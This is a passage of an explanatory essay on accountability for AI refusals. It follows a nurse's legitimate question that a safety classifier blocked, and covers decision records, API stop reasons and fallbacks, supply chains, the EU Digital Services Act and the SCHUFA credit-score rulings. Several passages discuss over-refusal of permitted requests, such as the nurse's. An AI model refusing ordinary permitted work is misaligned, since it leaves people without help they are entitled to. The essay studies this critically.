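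The missing note has a degree of responsibility of 1, compared with 1/2 for each setting, because adding it is the only single change here that gets the nurse an answer. Since anybody can claim to be a nurse, the note would have to come from a place that users can't edit, such as the instructions the vendor sends with every request.

The answer depends on which changes somebody tests and how large they are. Almost any refusal disappears if the threshold is high enough, so the useful comparison is with a setting that a careful company might have chosen. If a threshold of 0.7 would have let through 200 more harmful requests a day, the AI company may have been right to use 0.6. In that case, the company chose to accept that some requests like the nurse's would be refused, and it should be able to explain why.

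A rerun requires a record from the time of the decision, containing:

- the score from every classifier that ran;
- the versions of the classifier, the threshold and the action policy;
- the context, meaning everything the classifiers read, including the vendor's instructions, uploaded files and earlier messages;
- any override by a person, with that person's role and reason.

Each gap in the record can mislead an investigator. If nobody recorded the classifier's version, the investigator might test the question on a retrained classifier, get a score of 0.4 and conclude that the vendor's filter was solely to blame. If the context is missing, the question may get a different score than it did in the conversation. Without the action policy's version, nobody can tell whether a score of 0.62 led to a block because of a rule or a bug.

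Rerunning a decision doesn't always give the same result. A language model that writes out its reasoning might block the same question in seven runs out of ten, so the investigator has to repeat the test and report how often the model blocks the question. If the supplier has retired the old model, the investigator can't rerun the test and has only the stored score.

Scholars of accountability have recommended such records for years. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) builds on an approach called reviewability, in which an organization documents the whole process of a decision, starting with the problem the system was meant to solve. That would include the minutes of the meeting where somebody chose 0.6, since rerunning the pipeline can't recover them.

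Scores and version numbers take up little space. At 500 bytes per request, the service in the running example would store half a gigabyte a day. The context takes up more space and is much more sensitive, because a hospital's conversations may include patient details. The service could keep the full context only for the 1,200 or so requests a day that threshold B flags, but then it couldn't reconstruct why it missed a harmful request.

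### What the Claude API reveals

Anthropic's API shows how much of this record a developer might get. Every response has a stop reason, a field with the reason the model stopped writing. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, when a safety classifier stops a request, the stop reason is "refusal" and the API returns a normal response instead of an error. A developer who monitors only errors would therefore not notice that users were getting refusals.

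Another field gives the category of the refusal: cybersecurity, biology, frontier AI development, extraction of the model's reasoning, or general harms. The documented response has no score, threshold or classifier version. The vendor in the example could learn which policy area the nurse's question fell under, but not that it scored only 0.02 above the threshold. Withholding the score keeps it from attackers, but the vendor has to rely on Anthropic to investigate.

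A model can also refuse because of its training, without any classifier, and the API's documentation has differed on how to distinguish the two kinds of refusal. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide Anthropic published at the model's launch in June, that both kinds have the same stop reason and that the category identifies the classifier responsible. Anthropic now describes an empty category as "a normal, permanent value" for refusals that fit no named category, so an empty category doesn't prove that the model itself refused.

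Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gives a newer account, in which the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text and only classifiers produce the stop reason "refusal". A developer who counted stop reasons would miss every refusal by the model itself. A developer still following the June guide might take an empty category to mean that the model itself refused, and rewrite the prompt, even though a classifier caused the block and another model might have answered.

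The outcome also depends on whether and how the developer set up a fallback. Bricken and colleagues warn that no account-wide switch exists. Every request has to include the fallback setting, and programmers often forget it in code that builds its own requests, such as the code for a retry button. The nurse might get an answer from the weaker model, press "try again" and get a refusal, although the classifier made the same decision both times.

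When a fallback runs, the response names the model that answered and lists each attempt. A marker in the text shows which model declined and in what category. Later messages that go straight to the fallback model have no marker, because no model declined them. Someone who wants to know why one of these later messages got a weak answer may have to look back to the earlier message that was declined.

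The UK AI Security Institute has built such records into Inspect, its software for testing models, which logs both the model the tester requested and the one that answered. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that a refused task typically scores zero, just like a genuine failure, and describes a setting that raises an error instead. The guide says the API doesn't report a refusal's category once a fallback has answered, whereas Anthropic's current documentation includes the category in the marker. The guide may describe an older version of the interface, and the details that reach a log depend on which version the programmer used.

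### Many hands

In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in government. So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they contributed, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or the organization as a whole.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in 1996, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She described it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are treating errors as unavoidable "bugs", blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it, often through terms that users click to accept. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits her argument for machine learning.

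Machine learning makes the excuse about bugs more plausible, because every classifier makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can describe any wrong diagnosis as one of the errors they expected. A company with a false positive rate of 0.05% can describe the refusal the nurse received as one of the 500 it expects each day. Even if that is true, people chose the rate, and they may have known that medical staff would get far more than their share of the 500.

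A product message such as "Our safety system blocked this request" makes it even easier to blame the computer. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The bullet caused the injury, but it had no intentions and can't be held accountable.

Cooper and colleagues combine this moral argument with a definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An actor is accountable when it has to explain itself to a forum, such as a court, regulator or oversight committee, that can question it, judge it and perhaps penalize it. By that definition, even a perfect log doesn't make anyone accountable if no outsider can demand to see it. The nurse's natural forum is the hospital's management, which has a contract with the vendor but not with the AI company that set the threshold.

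People can also blame one person too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes accidents after which people blamed the nearest human operator, who had little control over the automated system. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

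If a company announces that "a human reviewed the decision", the content reviewer gets the blame for an outcome that the threshold and the workload largely determined. The reviewer may have only a couple of minutes for each flag, and may see a high score beside the text but nothing about who wrote it. A record of overrides can protect reviewers as well as expose them to blame, provided it includes what they could see and how much time they had.

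### Suppliers who can't see each other

Thompson's officials worked for one government, and most early proposals for algorithmic accountability also assumed a single organization. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that this assumption no longer fits how companies build software. Companies rent components from one another as online services. Each supplier keeps control of its own component while customers build products on it, and usually nobody controls the whole chain.

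Nobody can see the whole chain. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each participant knows about the others, which may extend only a step or two. A customer may notice that the product behaves oddly but be unable to tell which supplier caused it. *Position is Power* (2025) finds the same problem with language models, where several organizations in a chain can each add instructions that change the model's behavior, and each sees only its own.

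So no single company could produce the rerun table above. Of the two scores, the AI company has only its classifier's and the vendor has only the filter's. They could combine their records if every request carried an identifier that both companies stored, but the vendor has little power to insist on it. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a large provider depends little on each customer, while the customer may depend on the provider for its whole product. They also argue that providers arrange these chains to keep commercial control while limiting their legal responsibility.

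*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to how much each party contributed to the risk, knew about it, controlled it and could have prevented it. In the nurse's case, the AI company controlled the classifier but may not have known that a hospital was using it. The vendor did know, and could have prevented the refusal with one sentence of instructions, so it deserves a large share of the blame. The AI company's share would be larger if its classifier had ignored such instructions. This approach is sensible, but it requires the same facts as the rerun.

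Strict liability makes a company pay for harm regardless of fault, which avoids the inquiry. The many-hands problem has already prompted arguments for it, according to a review in the law journal Jotwell of Cobbe and colleagues' paper. Strict liability would help someone whose business lost money after a wrongful ban, but it would do less for the nurse, whose loss is hard to price. A company could also pay compensation without finding out which setting to fix.

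### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates services that carry or store other people's content, distinguishes between detecting content and deciding what to do about it. Under Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), a hosting service that removes a user's content or closes an account for breaking the law or the service's terms must give the user a statement of reasons. It must cover the facts, the rule and the ways to appeal. Where applicable, it must also disclose whether the service used automated means to find the content and whether it used them to make the decision.

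Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints about these decisions free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform can't decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means". The original decision can still be fully automatic. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, but its ruling doesn't bind the platform. Under Article 15, companies must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools.

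A platform that deletes its records after 30 days, or has retrained its classifier twice since the decision, can still have a person review the content six months later, but it can't establish why the system flagged it.

Online platforms also have to send their statements to a public database, which the European Commission has run since September 2023. The Commission's *API and Schema* has one field for whether detection was automated and another for how far the decision was automated. In its sample record, a trusted flagger (an organization whose reports get priority) found the content without automated detection, and the decision was partly automated. In moderation, it is also common for software to find a post and a person to decide what to do. The sample record has no score, threshold or classifier version, so it shows what type of process was used, but no one could rerun the decision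 from it.

In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* contained 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms described 43% of the decisions, about 1.6 billion, as fully automated. Most statements come from Google Shopping and concern product listings, so the 43% is a poor guide to how platforms treat speech. *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) examined 439 million statements from eight very large platforms and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically.

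The quality of the data is uneven. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analyzes 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The law requires platforms to file "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat typically filed on the day of the decision and YouTube a day later, but the median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. X also filed almost nothing in the first 56 days of the period.

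Some platforms also gave conflicting information in the database and in their own transparency reports. Earlier studies that Trujillo and colleagues cite had found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation, but their entries in the database described decisions that weren't fully automated. The companies may have drawn the line between detection and decision differently in their reports and in the database. Separate fields for detection and decision help only if everyone agrees where one stage ends. If a classifier flags a post and a fixed rule removes it, one employee might call that automated detection and another an automated decision.

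### Does the Act cover chatbots?

EU lawmakers adopted the Act weeks before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and its categories don't fit chatbots well. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request, and an online platform is a hosting service that also spreads that information to the public. An ordinary chatbot conversation is private, so Article 20's right to a human-supervised appeal probably doesn't apply to it. That right might apply to features that publish users' material, such as a gallery of user-made chatbots.

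Article 17 covers all hosting services, public or not. A chatbot company stores its users' messages and files, which is an argument for counting it as one, but the answers come from the company's own model rather than a user. If the article applies, a company that closed an account over what a user typed would have to explain the closure and disclose any automated detection. A single refusal fits the text less well, although Article 17 mentions suspending a service "in whole or in part". Rerouting to a weaker model fits even less well, since the user still gets an answer.

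The classification also affects whether a company must report a threat to the police. Under Article 18, a hosting service that learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life must promptly tell the authorities, even if the crime is only "likely to take place". The crime doesn't have to be imminent, whereas OpenAI's standard required imminence when the company decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge account.

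The company that supplies a classifier to a platform usually doesn't host the platform's content, so these duties fall on the platform. The platform has to give reasons for a decision based on a score it may not understand.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The EU's top court dealt with a similar gap in December 2023, in a case about credit scores (C-634/21). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses personal data to calculate the probability that somebody will repay a loan. A lender turned down an applicant after SCHUFA supplied unfavorable information.

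OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency outlined its method but withheld the weighting as a trade secret. It added that it only sent information to its business partners, who made the actual decisions.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in legal protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

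In a later case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, 2025), the court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure the company actually applied to their data. It suggested that a company might explain this by telling them how far different data would have changed the result, which is a version of the rerun test.

The same reasoning could apply to the supplier of a safety classifier if its customers closed accounts automatically whenever the score passed 0.9. But the GDPR's restriction applies only when the effects on the person are serious. Losing an account that holds years of email and a phone number, as happened to the father in San Francisco, might qualify, but a single refused question seldom would. The law also allows some automated decisions, for example when a contract requires them or the person explicitly consents, but the person can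 then usually ask for human intervention and contest the result.

A company could measure how strongly its reviewers rely on a classifier's score by tracking how often they overturn its flags. At threshold B in the running example, 42% of flags are wrong, so reviewers who judged each case well would overturn about 42% of them. If they overturn only 2%, the classifier is in effect making the decision, even if the reviewers are formally responsible for it. Whether the classifier's supplier counts as a decision-maker may therefore depend on the overturn rate, which the supplier can't see unless its customers share it.

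### Owners and excuses

Supporters of separating scores from responses can argue that it makes someone accountable for each choice. The Tumbler Ridge case offers some evidence for this. OpenAI had separate criteria for flagging an account, banning it and calling the police, so critics could challenge the criteria for police reports, and the company could change them without retraining a classifier. If a single model had made the whole decision, critics would have had no separate rule to dispute. Prompted guards have this problem because their thresholds are implicit in the wording of a prompt.

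The opposite worry is that separating the score from the decision gives everyone an excuse. The supplier can truthfully say it only provided a score, and the developer can truthfully say it only followed one. SCHUFA used the supplier's defense in a real dispute. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, found a similar attitude among the 27 AI engineers they interviewed. Many saw the questions in ethics guidelines as outside their power or responsibility, because their module was only one part of a product that somebody else would finish.

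The evidence for the excuse is somewhat stronger because it comes from what companies and engineers have said, while the benefit depends on conditions that are often missing. An owner needs the power to change the setting and enough information to choose it well. Developers who use AWS's scoring tool can change the setting, but they are guessing if they have never measured the classifier's errors on their own traffic, and naming them as owners doesn't give them that information. The supplier is better placed to explain what a score of 0.6 means.

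Contracts could close part of the gap by requiring each company to keep its part of the record under a shared identifier and to produce it within, say, a week of a complaint. They could also require the company whose product the user sees to answer every complaint, and let it recover its costs from a supplier when the rerun shows that the supplier's setting was at fault. The nurse could then complain to that company without needing to know that a second one existed.

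A small vendor could be held responsible for refusals that it can't explain or prevent, shielding the much larger supplier from blame. The SCHUFA ruling reduces that risk when the effects on a person are serious enough, because that person can demand an explanation directly from the company that produced the score. For an ordinary refused question, the vendor has only the rights it negotiated with the supplier.
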